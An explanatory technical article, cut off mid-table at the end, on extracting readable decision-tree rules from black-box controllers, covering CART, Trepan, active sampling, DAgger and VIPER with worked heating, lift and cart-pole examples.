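# Extracting rule sets of chosen complexity from black-box controllers with decision trees

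## Controllers, decision trees and rules

A controller is a function that takes the current state of a system and returns an action. A thermostat, for example, takes the room temperature and returns "on" or "off" by a rule that anyone can understand. Many good controllers are much harder to understand. They are neural networks with many numerical weights, or optimisation programs that compute each action afresh, and even an engineer who has the complete code cannot tell from it when the heating will come on. Such a controller is called a black box because people can observe its output for any input but cannot understand, or do not have access to, its inner workings.

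Rule extraction with decision trees gives an approximate, readable version of a black-box controller. An engineer runs the controller on many states, records the action it returns for each, and fits a decision tree to the record. Each path from the tree's root to a leaf is an if-then rule. The engineer can cap the number of rules and the length of each, but a shorter rule set usually matches the controller less closely. Some users extract rules to understand the controller or check it for faults, while others want to replace the controller with the tree.

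### States, actions and return

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a family of methods that adjust a controller by trial and error so that it collects more reward. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, defines a state as a snapshot of all the information needed to choose an action. For a heated house, that might be the indoor and outdoor temperatures and the time of day. Actions can be discrete, like "on" and "off", or continuous, like a valve opening anywhere between 0 and 100%.

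Time runs in steps. At each step the controller receives the state and returns an action; the system then moves to a new state and produces a reward, a single number that scores what has just happened. A designer writes the reward function so that a high total means a job well done. For the house it might subtract the cost of the energy used, plus a penalty for every degree below what the occupants want. An episode is one complete run, from a starting state until a time limit or some final state (a robot falls over, say) ends it. The return is the total reward collected in the run. Researchers often give later rewards less weight:

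G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the first reward, R₂ is the second, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 1, the return is the sum of the rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 per step gives a return of at most 10, however long the run.

In this literature, "policy" and "controller" mean the same thing. Some policies return a probability for each action instead of a single action. Each rule ends in one action, so extracting rules from such a policy requires first choosing one action for each state.

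The definition of a state implicitly assumes that the current state holds everything relevant about the past. If a controller also relies on a memory of earlier readings, a tree that receives only the latest reading cannot reproduce the controller's behavior. Santana mentions a common remedy for missing information: adding the last few observations to the input. This also works for a tree, but the rules then contain more variables.

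### The usual black boxes

*Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) compares the two techniques that produce the black boxes considered here. Reinforcement learning yields an explicit function of the state, typically a neural network, whose parameters are adjusted during training over many interactions with the system or a simulator. Model predictive control solves an optimisation problem at every time step instead of using a ready-made function. It uses an internal model to predict where candidate sequences of actions would lead from the current state, finds the best sequence, applies the start of it, and solves again at the next step. Engineers favour model predictive control where measurements are scarce and a tractable model describes the system well, and reinforcement learning suits settings that can generate a lot of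 training data. Both are used in robotics, process control, energy systems and autonomous driving.

The two are opaque in different ways. A network's behaviour is spread over its weights. A predictive controller may have a readable model and cost function, but its action appears only once the solver has run, and the code contains no explicit rule such as turning on the heating below 20 °C. Some controllers mix the two, such as the heating and cooling controller in *Go Beyond Black-box Policies* (2024), which combines a model of the building, learned from historical data, with a randomised optimiser. These differences hardly matter for extraction, because all these controllers return an action when given a state. A black-box controller used to supply the correct labels for a tree is called an oracle.

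### How CART grows a tree

A decision tree is a branching series of tests. Each internal node holds a condition such as "indoor temperature is at most 20 °C". A state follows one branch if it meets the condition and the other if it doesn't, until it reaches a leaf, which holds an action. The standard algorithm for growing one is CART (Classification and Regression Trees), which Breiman, Friedman, Olshen and Stone published in 1984. *Fifty Years of Classification and Regression Trees* (Loh, 2014) traces CART's search procedure to a program from 1963. CART's additions included pruning, which means growing a large tree first and then replacing branches with leaves.

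CART starts from a table of labeled examples. In conventional tree induction, the table is fixed, there is no oracle to query, and the labels usually record real-world outcomes, such as whether a borrower repaid. In extraction, each label is the action the oracle returned. Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2021), in *Metafeatures-Based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data*, use CART this way on classifiers, and explain that a tree fitted to the black box's predictions can match those predictions substantially better than a tree fitted to the true labels.

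At the root, CART tries every variable and every threshold that would divide the states differently. A variable with n distinct values allows n − 1 such splits, so 100 states described by three variables give at most 297 candidates. For each candidate, CART measures how mixed the labels are in each of the two resulting groups and averages the two values, weighted by group size. It keeps the split with the lowest average, then repeats the search inside each group.

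The usual measure of mixture is Gini impurity. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the different labels in a group, then

Gini = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …)

The Gini impurity of a group of states is the chance that two states drawn at random from it, with replacement, have different labels. It is 0 when all the states have the same label. With two labels, its maximum is 0.5, which occurs when the group is split evenly between them.

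Take 100 states of a heating controller. The oracle returns "on" for 60 of them and "off" for 40, so the impurity at the root is 1 − (0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.48. Suppose the best candidate is a split on indoor temperature at 20 °C:

| Group | States | On | Off | Gini impurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All states | 100 | 60 | 40 | 0.48 |
| At most 20 °C | 50 | 48 | 2 | 0.0768 |
| Above 20 °C | 50 | 12 | 38 | 0.3648 |

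Each group holds half the states, so the weighted average is (0.0768 + 0.3648) / 2, or about 0.22. Each leaf takes the most common action among its states, which is "on" for the cold group and "off" for the warm one. The tree's fidelity is the share of states on which it agrees with the controller, here (48 + 38) / 100, or 86%. A tree with no split would return "on" for every state and have a fidelity of 60%.

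The warm group is still fairly mixed, so CART would try to split it again. Suppose the outdoor temperature separates it well. Of the 11 warm-house states with frost outside (0 °C or less), 10 are "on" and 1 is "off". Of the other 39, 2 are "on" and 37 are "off". The tree now has three leaves and agrees with the controller on 95 states.

A split can lower impurity without raising fidelity. CART might instead divide the 50 cold states into 40 that are all "on" and 10, of which 8 are "on". Impurity falls, but both new leaves return "on", so the tree gains a rule but no fidelity. This is one reason extracted trees can have more rules than they need.

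Splitting stops when a group is pure or when the tree reaches a size limit, such as a maximum depth set by the user. The search is greedy, meaning that each node gets the split that looks best at that moment, regardless of what later splits could achieve. The *Decision Trees* manual page of scikit-learn, a Python library that implements a version of CART, explains that finding the optimal tree is an NP-complete problem (no known method is fast in general) and that a greedy algorithm cannot guarantee the best tree.

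For continuous actions, CART grows a regression tree. It typically chooses splits that reduce the squared error, and each leaf returns the average action of its states. The tree's output therefore changes in steps. For example, if the original controller opens a valve smoothly as the room cools, the tree jumps from one fixed opening to the next.

### From paths to rules

A rule consists of the conditions on one path from the root to a leaf, joined by "and", followed by the leaf's action. The three-leaf heating tree gives:

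- If the indoor temperature is at most 20 °C, then on.
- If the indoor temperature is above 20 °C and the outdoor temperature is at most 0 °C, then on.
- If the indoor temperature is above 20 °C and the outdoor temperature is above 0 °C, then off.

These rules never conflict and together cover every state, because a state either meets or fails the condition at each node and so follows exactly one path to one leaf. Each leaf gives one rule, and the order of the rules does not matter. No rule has more conditions than the depth of the tree. A rule can have fewer, since two tests of the same variable on one path often merge. For example, "at most 22 °C and at most 20 °C" becomes "at most 20 °C".

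Coverage guarantees only that the rules give an answer for every state. For example, an indoor reading of 45 °C, perhaps from a broken sensor, falls under one of the last two rules even if the table never contained such a state.

Some methods give up the no-conflict property to get shorter rules. C4.5, another tree algorithm, turns its tree into a rule set and then, according to the scikit-learn documentation, deletes a condition wherever the rule is more accurate without it. The shortened rule applies to more states than its original path did and can overlap with neighbouring rules. C4.5 therefore has to order the rules, and a reader has to take that order into account.

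### Reading the weights or questioning the controller

Rule extraction began with neural-network classifiers, well before anyone applied it to today's controllers. *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviews 89 papers and dates the first method to 1988. It divides the methods into three types, following a 1995 survey by Andrews, Diederich and Tickle. Decompositional methods derive rules for each hidden and output unit, then chain these into rules that run from input to output. Pedagogical methods use only the network's outputs for chosen inputs. Eclectic methods combine the two, examining the units but producing input-to-output rules directly.

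Decompositional methods, which read a network's weights, can be exact. *Towards Interpretable ANNs* (2020) presents an algorithm that converts a network into a decision tree without approximation. But exactness does not keep the tree small, and the same paper acknowledges that decompositional methods have computational and scaling problems on large networks. They also work only on networks, so they cannot be used on a predictive controller built around a solver.

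Querying only requires supplying a state and observing the action, so it works on any controller. Craven and Shavlik (1995) introduced an early example, Trepan, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. The algorithm builds its tree from queries to the network. *Go Beyond Black-box Policies* similarly queries a building controller, but uses plain CART. It samples likely inputs, reduces the randomised optimiser's choices to one action per input, and fits a tree in which every node tests a single input variable.

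### Judging the rules

The 1995 survey by Andrews, Diederich and Tickle also proposed four criteria for judging extracted rules. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, gives them precise forms:

- **Fidelity** is the share of test examples on which the rules give the same output as the network.
- **Accuracy** is the share on which the rules give the correct output.
- **Consistency** holds if rules extracted in different training sessions classify the test examples alike.
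- **Comprehensibility** depends on the number of rules and the number of conditions in each.

Fidelity and accuracy conflict where the network is wrong, because rules that copy its errors lose accuracy and rules that correct them lose fidelity. Zhou calls this the fidelity-accuracy dilemma.

Consistency, in this form, concerns a tree's outputs, not its structure. This distinction is useful because small changes in the data can make CART grow a completely different tree, but different trees may still make similar predictions. When Loh ran several tree algorithms on the same measurements of iris flowers, the trees varied in structure, but their predictions matched for a large majority of the flowers. The counts used to measure comprehensibility are a rough proxy, because even a set of only three rules is obscure if its variables mean nothing to the reader.

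Accuracy does not apply directly to controllers. Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?*, points out that a control task has no list of correct actions to compare against, and proposes expected return as the nearest equivalent. Fidelity still applies but becomes ambiguous, because it can be measured on the states the controller visits or on those the tree visits when it is in control, and the results can differ.

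Closed-loop performance is how well the system behaves when the tree itself chooses every action, measured by return or by the share of runs completed. An open-loop test leaves out how the system's response to one action affects the next choice. *Extraction of supervisory building control rules from model predictive control of windows* (2012) reports open-loop tests in which rules from CART and two other methods recovered about 90% of the original optimiser's energy savings; closed-loop savings could differ. Fidelity counts every disagreement equally, even though some wrong actions may do no harm in operation while others may end the run. A wrong action also takes the system to states that the controller would not have reached, where the tree had few training examples and is more likely to make further errors.

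## Asking the controller questions to grow a tree

CART has less data for each split as it works down a tree. If 1,000 recorded states reach the root and every split divides them evenly, only about 31 reach each node five levels down, and CART must choose a variable, a threshold and eventually an action using only those 31. With a fixed table of examples, the only remedy is to collect more. If the controller can serve as an oracle, it is easier to make up states that meet the conditions on the path to the node and ask the controller for its action in each, until the node has enough labelled states. The resulting tree then depends on how closely the made-up states resemble those the system visits.

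### How Trepan generates its examples

Craven and Shavlik built Trepan on this idea. *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996) gives the fullest account of Trepan. The user supplies the oracle, along with a set of example inputs and a limit on the tree's size. For a controller, the example inputs are states logged during its runs.

Trepan begins by relabelling every example with the oracle's output. It then models the distribution of each input variable separately, ignoring any relation between variables. For a variable with a few fixed values, it counts how often each occurs. For a continuous variable, it places a bell curve on every recorded value and averages the curves, a method called kernel density estimation. With m recorded values, each curve has a width of 1/√m, so the estimate gets sharper with more data.

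To generate a state for a node, Trepan limits each variable's distribution to the range allowed by the path to that node, then draws one value from each. For the path "indoor temperature above 20 °C", it draws an indoor temperature from the part of the distribution above 20 °C and an outdoor temperature from the full distribution. The oracle then labels the new state.

Trepan generates extra examples and asks the controller to label them whenever fewer than a set minimum of real examples reach a node. The minimum was 1,000 in Craven and Shavlik's experiments and 10,000 in most of Craven's later ones. If the minimum is 1,000 and only 20 logged states reach a node, Trepan generates the other 980, so 98% of the states used to choose the node's split come from the input model.

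Trepan partly corrects for the missing relations between variables. It re-estimates the distributions from the real examples at a node and, if they differ from the ones in use higher up according to a statistical test, uses the new ones from there down. If cold weather goes with a cold house, Trepan will then draw lower outdoor temperatures in the cold-house branch than in the warm-house branch. The test is meant to prevent Trepan from using a distribution estimated from too few examples.

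Queries take little computation when the oracle is a network, but a predictive controller has to run its solver for each one. A tree with 31 internal nodes has 32 leaves, which makes 63 nodes in total. At 10,000 states per node, Trepan could need up to 630,000 answers. If the solver takes a tenth of a second, that is more than 17 hours of computing, although the queries for any one node can run in parallel.

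### Conditions with several terms

A CART condition tests one variable. Trepan also builds m-of-n conditions, which hold when at least m of n listed terms are true. For the heating controller, one might be "at least 2 of: indoor temperature at most 20 °C, outdoor temperature at most 0 °C, time before 7 am". A tree needs five internal nodes and six leaves to express this with single-variable conditions, but only one internal node and two leaves with the m-of-n condition.

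There are too many such conditions to try them all, so Trepan starts from the best single-variable test and extends it. It scores candidates by information gain, the amount by which a split lowers entropy (an alternative to Gini impurity). Trepan can loosen a condition by adding a term and keeping m the same, so "indoor at most 20 °C" becomes "indoor at most 20 °C or outdoor at most 0 °C". It can also tighten the condition by adding the term and raising m by one, which replaces the "or" in this example with "and". It accepts a change only if the gain rises and a significance test shows that the new condition divides the states differently. At the end, it tries deleting each term and drops those that contribute nothing.

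These conditions make it harder to draw states. Suppose a path requires at least one of two terms, and under the input model the first holds with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 1/2. Trepan picks one term to impose, favouring the likelier (probabilities 2/5 and 3/5), and draws everything else freely. The generated states don't quite follow the model's distribution restricted to the condition, although Craven treats them as if they did. Both terms hold in 40% of the generated states, compared with 25% in the restricted distribution. Trepan also never uses the same variable in two m-of-n conditions on one path, because finding a state that satisfies them all could become a hard search problem.

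Craven compared Trepan with a version limited to single-variable tests on six classification data sets. On most of them, the m-of-n trees had higher fidelity for the same number of nodes. The difference was largest for a network that recognises promoters (stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene starts), where a single m-of-n node had higher fidelity than much larger single-variable trees. But the full promoter trees averaged 11.7 internal nodes and 105.5 terms, or about nine terms per condition, so limiting the number of nodes alone will not keep such a tree readable.

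### Which node to expand next

If a tree grows until every leaf is pure, the order in which it grows makes little difference. Under a size limit the order decides which splits the tree gets at all. Trepan keeps a queue of leaves and always expands the one with the highest score:

f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

Here reach(n) is the estimated share of all states that arrive at node n, and fidelity(n) is the share of those on which the node's action matches the oracle's. The score reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)) is the share of all states that the tree gets wrong at that node. The leaves' scores add up to the tree's total disagreement with the oracle, and each leaf's score is the most that a subtree grown there could add to the tree's fidelity.

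The cold-house leaf of the heating tree has a reach of 0.5 and a fidelity of 0.96, so it scores 0.5 × (1 − 0.96) = 0.02. A second leaf with a reach of 0.1 and a fidelity of 0.6 scores 0.1 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.04. Trepan expands the second leaf first, even though only a fifth as many states reach it, because a perfect subtree there would add four percentage points to the tree's fidelity, compared with two at the cold-house leaf.

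If the heating tree is limited to two internal nodes, it has one left after the first split, on indoor temperature. At that point the cold-house leaf scores 0.02 and the warm-house leaf scores 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.12, which together account for the missing 14% of fidelity. Best-first growth uses the second node to split the warm-house leaf on outdoor temperature, which raises fidelity from 86% to 95%. An algorithm that always finished the left-hand branch first would split the cold-house leaf instead and could not exceed 88%.

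The score is only an upper limit, and the actual gain may be far lower. If the oracle's choice depends on the sum of two variables, the boundary between its actions is diagonal, and a leaf on that boundary can keep a high score through many splits that each improve fidelity only a little. The measured benefit of best-first growth was also smaller than the heating example suggests. When Craven compared it with adding a whole level at a time, the fidelity curves were close on all six data sets. Best-first growth clearly gave finer control of size, because it can stop at any number of internal nodes, while growth by levels gives complete trees of 1, 3, 7, 15 or 31.

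Trepan closes a leaf for good once all its states have the same label and there are enough of them to trust. To be confident that at most a share ε of the states reaching the leaf have a different label, it requires

z²(1 − ε)/ε

unanimous states, where z comes from the normal distribution and depends on the confidence level. For ε = 0.05 and 95% confidence, z is 1.645 and the answer is 52 states. A single dissenting state keeps the leaf in the queue, but usually with a tiny score. Growth ends when the queue is empty or the tree reaches its limit, which was 15 internal nodes in the first experiments and 31 in most of the later ones. Trepan can then go back through the sequence of trees it has grown and return the one with the highest fidelity on held-out examples. Last, it merges any subtree whose leaves all return the same action, which removes splits that lowered impurity without changing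 any output.

### A lift controller in four conditions

On four classification data sets, Craven and Shavlik grew trees with about 9 to 12 internal nodes and measured fidelities between 86% and 96%. These trees were more accurate than those C4.5 grew from the original data. In a later experiment, Craven used a controller as the oracle. It was a network that Crites and Barto had trained by reinforcement learning to run the four lifts of a simulated ten-storey building, and it outperformed the best hand-designed methods. The network receives 31 variables, including which call buttons passengers have pressed and where the other lifts are, and decides whether a lift should stop or continue.

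Craven logged 16,623 states from 30 simulated hours of downward traffic and gave them to Trepan. The tree had four internal nodes with a total of 14 terms. The log contained no upward traffic, but the tree's fidelity was about 91% and 92% on two mixtures that included it, compared with 89.4% on fresh downward traffic.

The network estimates a long-run value for each action and chooses the action with the higher value. In most of the states where the tree chose differently, the two values were nearly equal. Craven suggested a third label, "either", for such states. These near-ties make the 10% disagreement look fairly harmless, but the experiment measured only fidelity, not waiting times with the tree controlling the lifts. A comparable experiment on a network that forecasts exchange rates did include a practical test. A five-node tree matched only about 80% of the network's up-or-down forecasts,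 yet trading on the tree's forecasts gave a profit curve close to the network's. However, that test was open-loop, since the forecasts did not affect the market.

### Active sampling from a fitted distribution

*Interpretability via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) also supplements the logged states at each node with generated ones, but it uses ordinary single-variable conditions and a richer model of the inputs, a mixture of Gaussians fitted to the logged states. The mixture is a set of clusters, each with a weight and, for every variable, a mean and a standard deviation. The variables are independent within each cluster but can be correlated across the mixture as a whole. For instance, a winter cluster can combine a cold house with cold weather.

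The conditions on a path reduce to one interval per variable, so the algorithm can sample directly inside a node. It multiplies each cluster's weight by the probability that a state from that cluster falls within all the intervals, then rescales the weights so that they sum to 1. It picks a cluster using these new weights and draws each variable from that cluster's bell curve, cut off at the ends of the interval. Suppose a winter cluster has weight 0.7 and a mean indoor temperature of 18 °C, and a summer cluster has weight 0.3 and a mean of 24 °C, both with a standard deviation of 2 °C. At the node "indoor temperature above 20 °C", about 16% of winter states and 98% of summer states qualify. The new weights are 0.27 and 0.73, so most of the generated states are now summer ones.

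The split objective is CART's, with Gini impurity weighted by how many states reach the node:

H(n) = reach(n) × Gini(n)

gain = H(n) − H(left child) − H(right child)

At each step the algorithm splits the leaf with the largest gain. It compares leaves on a separate sample, so that a split isn't made ahead of better ones because its gain was high by chance. In the heating tree, splitting the warm-house leaf on outdoor temperature has a gain of 0.126. Splitting the cold-house leaf into two leaves that both return "on" has a gain of 0.006, although it doesn't improve fidelity. Trepan would also split the warm-house leaf first, but its score counts the errors at a leaf, while this gain measures how much the best available split would reduce the mix of outputs there.

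*Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2018) proves that, with enough samples per node, the extracted tree comes arbitrarily close to the one the same greedy search would grow from unlimited samples. This addresses overfitting to a small log, but it doesn't guarantee that a greedy tree of that size matches the controller well, or that the fitted distribution resembles the states the system visits.

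The test controller balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. Its four inputs are the positions and velocities of the cart and pole, and it is essentially a lookup table. The 2018 tests used 100 states logged from its runs and 200 more generated for each node. The other black box in that paper was a random forest (a large set of trees that vote) that predicts diabetes risk from 384 variables. The training data held 404 patients' records, and the algorithm generated 1,000 new ones for each node. The 2018 paper measures fidelity by F1 score, which combines the share of the tree's positive labels that the black box confirms with the share of the black box's positive labels that the tree finds. A score of 1 is perfect.

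| Test | Measure | Active sampling | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, 2017 | States matched | 86.8% | 83.8% |
| Cart-pole, 2017 | Return with the tree in charge (controller: 200) | 190.0 | 35.6 |
| Cart-pole, 2018 | F1 against the controller | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Diabetes risk, 2018 | F1 against the random forest | 0.31 | 0.24 |

The 2017 baseline was CART, trained only on the logged states. Both trees could have up to 31 nodes, including leaves. Their fidelity differed by three points, but the CART tree's return was less than a fifth of the other tree's, a gap that fidelity alone would not have shown.

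The 2018 baselines also included born-again trees, an earlier method that generates states from the whole distribution and discards those that do not fit the path. If 1% of states reach a node, that method needs about 20,000 draws to get 200 usable ones. Bastani and colleagues gave both methods the same total number of samples, and active sampling did better at every tree size, particularly for larger trees. The remaining baselines, rule lists and decision sets, are less directly comparable because their algorithms needed continuous variables to be split into bins first. This turned the four cart-pole inputs into 28 and probably accounts for part of the performance gap.

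The tree's F1 score of 0.31 on the diabetes task beats the baselines but is still poor. If precision and recall were equal, the tree would find only 31% of the patients the forest marks as high-risk, and 69% of the tree's own high-risk labels would not match the forest's. This is a weak basis for using the tree to explain the forest.

### States that never occur

Suppose a heating controller also reads whether the boiler is running and whether the supply pipe is hot. The boiler runs half the time, and the pipe is hot exactly when it runs. If Trepan draws the two values independently, half the generated states combine a running boiler with a cold pipe or an idle boiler with a hot one. The controller returns an action for these states too, but nobody trained or tested it on them, so the action could be anything. Trepan counts them in both reach and fidelity. A leaf's score of 0.04 may come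 entirely from such states, and Trepan then uses the next node allowed by the size limit for rules about states that cannot occur.

Once the tree has split on the boiler, re-estimating the distributions solves the problem below that split, since every real example with the boiler running has a hot pipe. But the tree has to use a split on the boiler first, and Craven found that re-estimation made almost no difference to fidelity on any of the six data sets.

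The clearest evidence that generated examples can do harm comes from one of those six data sets, on diagnosing faults in telephone lines, where many variables depend on one another. Trepan's fidelity there was 89.3%, but it rose above 95% when Trepan used only the real examples, relabelled by the oracle. Removing the generated examples lowered fidelity on three of the other data sets and made little difference on the remaining two, one of which had 20,000 real examples. Craven also tried drawing values uniformly from the allowed ranges, which was considerably worse on three data sets, most of all the telephone one. Controllers are probably closer to the telephone case than to the others, because the variables of a physical system (position and velocity, or the temperatures of adjoining rooms) tend to move together.

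A mixture of Gaussians captures some of this, but if two variables stay within a narrow diagonal band, the mixture needs many small clusters to follow it, and 100 logged states are enough to fit only a few. Bastani and colleagues suggest more expressive input distributions for future work. The log can also cover some kinds of states better than others. Their seven-node cart-pole tree pushes right exactly when the pole's velocity is at least −0.286 and its angle is at least −0.071. It earned a return of 152.3, but it treats left and right differently. Bastani and colleagues attribute this to the cart's initial movement to the left, which leaves states with rightward movement relatively unexplored.

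Some states missing from the log are still worth a rule. A hot pipe with an idle boiler is impossible in this house, but a pole can lean further than the controller would ever let it, and a tree that makes mistakes will meet that state. Craven suggested taking query states from saved sensor readings or a simulator instead of a fitted distribution. A faithful simulator never produces impossible states, but whether it produces the leaning pole depends on which policy is in control. Later methods therefore sample along trajectories with the tree itself in control.

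## Collecting states while the tree itself is in control

A tree fitted only to a controller's own runs can reach states unlike any in those runs. On cart-pole, one wrong push can make the pole lean further than in any logged state. The tree then returns the action of a leaf that CART fitted to quite different states, and that action may well be wrong too, making the lean worse. Logging more of the controller's runs hardly helps, because the controller keeps the pole nearly upright in all of them.

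Small error rates can grow into large ones this way. Suppose a tree has a fidelity of 99% on the controller's states but never picks a right action again after its first error. In a run of 10 steps, it makes about 0.5 errors on average. In a run of 100 steps it makes about 37, not the 1 that a fidelity of 99% would suggest. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the general limit. If each step costs between 0 and 1, and a policy errs on a share ε of the oracle's states, then over T steps

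cost of the policy ≤ cost of the oracle + T²ε

In some problems the extra cost does grow with the square of T, but many systems tolerate errors better. A house cools slowly, so after one wrong "off" command the next state still resembles the logged ones, and the number of errors stays close to Tε.

The same paper demonstrates the problem in a racing game where a kart can fall off the track. Ross and colleagues fitted a linear controller (not a tree) to a person's steering, and adding more laps of that person's driving did not reduce the falls. The laps were all alike and contained few recoveries from mistakes. In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program, and the fitted controller often got stuck against obstacles. The planner always jumped well before an obstacle, so its runs contained no examples of getting away from one.

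### DAgger

The remedy that Ross and colleagues propose is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which collects states from the learner's own runs:

1. Run the oracle and record the states it visits, with its action in each.
2. Fit a policy to the record.
3. Run that policy. For every state it visits, ask the oracle for its action and add the pair to the record. The policy's own action is the one that moves the system.
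4. Fit a new policy to the whole record and go back to step 3.
5. After a set number of rounds, return the policy that does best in validation.

With one lap per round, the kart stopped falling off the track altogether after 15 rounds.

Early policies make so many mistakes that they visit states a better policy will never reach. DAgger therefore lets the oracle choose a share of the actions in step 3, as long as that share shrinks over the rounds. In the Mario game, halving the oracle's share each round raised the average distance from 2,980 to 3,030, on stages about 4,250 long. The gain is small, but useless states do more harm to a tree with a size limit, because it can use some of its few splits on them.

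With enough rounds, at least one of the policies satisfies

cost of the policy ≤ cost of the oracle + uTε + a constant

Here ε is the lowest average error that any single policy of the chosen kind achieves on the states from all rounds. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the oracle takes over immediately afterwards. If the oracle can bring a leaning pole upright within a few steps, u stays small however long the run is, and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. If one wrong push makes the pole fall whatever the oracle does next, u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than the earlier one. DAgger also has to run bad policies to collect states, which is easy in a simulator but unpleasant for people living in a house it controls.

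*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) repeats the argument for agents built on language models. However, *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) shows that quadratic growth isn't inevitable. Behaviour cloning means fitting a policy only to the oracle's runs. With a logarithmic loss, the number of runs it needs can be independent of T, provided that the total reward stays within a fixed range and the class of policies isn't too complex. Collecting states online then has no general advantage without further assumptions. This result is less reassuring for small trees, because it concerns how quickly more data reduces the error, and a tree with five rules may be unable to match the oracle however much data it is fitted to.

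### VIPER line by line

DAgger treats all disagreements with the oracle alike. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) found that this makes trees much larger than necessary. Their algorithm, VIPER, concentrates on states where a wrong action has serious consequences. They wanted small trees mainly because safety properties are easier to prove for them.

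VIPER needs the oracle's action values as well as its actions. The action value Q(s, a) is the return to expect from taking action a in state s and leaving all later actions to the oracle. V(s) is the value of the oracle's own action in s. The user sets the number of rounds, N, and the number of runs per round, M. The algorithm is:

1. Start with an empty record.
2. Make the oracle the current policy.
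3. Repeat lines 4 to 7 N times.
4. Make M runs with the current policy in control, and label every visited state with the oracle's action.
5. Add these labelled states to the record.
6. Draw a training table at random from the record, giving each state a chance proportional to its weight, V(s) − min Q(s, a).
7. Grow a tree from the table with CART and make it the current policy.
8. Return whichever of the N trees performs best in validation.

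Apart from line 6, this is DAgger with CART as the learner. The weights affect only which states enter the table, so CART needs no change and its usual size limits still apply.

The minimum in line 6 is taken over all actions, so a state's weight is the value that the worst action would lose. A state whose two actions are worth 100 and 0 has a weight of 100, while one whose actions are worth 100 and 99 has a weight of 1. A record of 1,000 states from a heating controller can illustrate how these weights affect a small tree. In 20 of the states, the living room is warm but a water pipe in the attic is about to freeze, so the oracle turns the heating on.

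| Situation | States | Oracle's action | Value of "on" | Value of "off" | Weight | Expected share of the new table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm room, safe pipe | 900 | off | 99 | 100 | 1 | 30% |
| Cool room, safe pipe | 80 | on | 100 | 99 | 1 | 3% |
| Warm room, freezing pipe | 20 | on | 100 | 0 | 100 | 67% |

A tree with one split can test the room temperature or the pipe temperature, but not both. On the original record, CART chooses the room temperature, which gives the right action in 980 states, compared with 920 for the pipe temperature. On the reweighted table, it chooses the pipe temperature. This lowers fidelity from 98% to 92%, but each of this tree's 80 errors has a penalty of 1, while each of the other tree's 20 errors has a penalty of 100.

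The weight is cruder than it could be because it is based on the worst action rather than the one the tree is likely to take. If three actions are worth 100, 99 and 0, the state gets a weight of 100 even if the tree never chooses the third.

Some oracles don't have action values. A deep Q-network computes them, but a network trained by policy gradients (a method that adjusts action probabilities directly) returns only a probability for each action. For these networks, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of the probability in place of Q. A state with probabilities of 98% and 2% then has a weight of 3.9, and one with 55% and 45% has a weight of 0.2. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, uses the gap between the network's raw scores (logits) for its two most likely actions. With only two actions, this gives the same weight, since a difference in logits equals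 a difference in log-probabilities. Both substitutes measure how strongly the network prefers an action, which can be very strong even when the choice hardly matters. With a predictive controller, the engineer can estimate the real values by fixing the first action and solving again, which requires an extra solver run for each alternative.

### What the theory guarantees

One identity in the VIPER paper holds for every policy, including a tree of any size:

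return lost = sum over all steps of the average of V(s) − Q(s, the tree's action)

The average covers the states that the tree itself reaches at that step, so the loss depends on how often the tree reaches each state and how much value its action there loses. VIPER approximates the frequency by running the tree, so that frequently visited states appear in the record more often, and approximates the lost value with the weight.

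For learners that meet certain conditions, Bastani and colleagues derive the bound

return lost ≤ Tε + a constant

up to logarithmic factors. Here ε counts each error multiplied by the weight of its state, whereas DAgger's bound, uTε, charges every error at the worst possible rate. Take cart-pole with 200 steps and a reward of 1 per step, so that a fatal push can cost up to 200. Suppose the best tree errs on 1% of states, all with a weight of at most 1. DAgger's bound allows a loss of 200 × 200 × 0.01 = 400, which is more than the entire return. The weighted bound allows 200 × 0.01 × 1 = 2. If the same errors all fell on states with a weight of 200, the weighted bound would also be 400.

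The theorem is about Q-DAgger, the general algorithm behind VIPER, and doesn't strictly cover CART trees. It requires a no-regret learner, meaning one whose average error over the rounds approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight. The standard way to get this is to use a loss that is convex in the policy's parameters. A tree's loss isn't convex, because moving a threshold changes nothing until it passes a data point, and then the error jumps. CART's search is also greedy and sensitive to small changes in the data, so a later tree can be worse than an earlier one.

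Bastani and colleagues accordingly call their use of CART a heuristic. Even for a learner that meets the theorem's conditions, the number of rounds the theorem requires grows with the product of the squares of T and the largest weight. In the cart-pole example, that is 200² × 200², or 1.6 billion, before constants and logarithms. Their experiment on the video game Pong used 80 rounds. In practice, the better safeguard is line 8, which chooses a tree by its performance.

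### Higher fidelity, worse performance

The VIPER paper also contains an example in which the policy that agrees more often with the oracle earns less. With convenient numbers, it is a corridor with positions from −9 to 9, where a controller starts at 0 and has 30 steps. At −8, a door leads down to a reward of 30. The right-hand end, at 9, gives a reward of 29.5, and the left-hand end gives nothing. The oracle walks left to −8 and takes the door. Now compare two simple policies on the states that each one visits:

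| Policy | Agrees with the oracle | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Always left | 9 of 10 states | 0 |
| Always right | 1 of 10 states | 29.5 |

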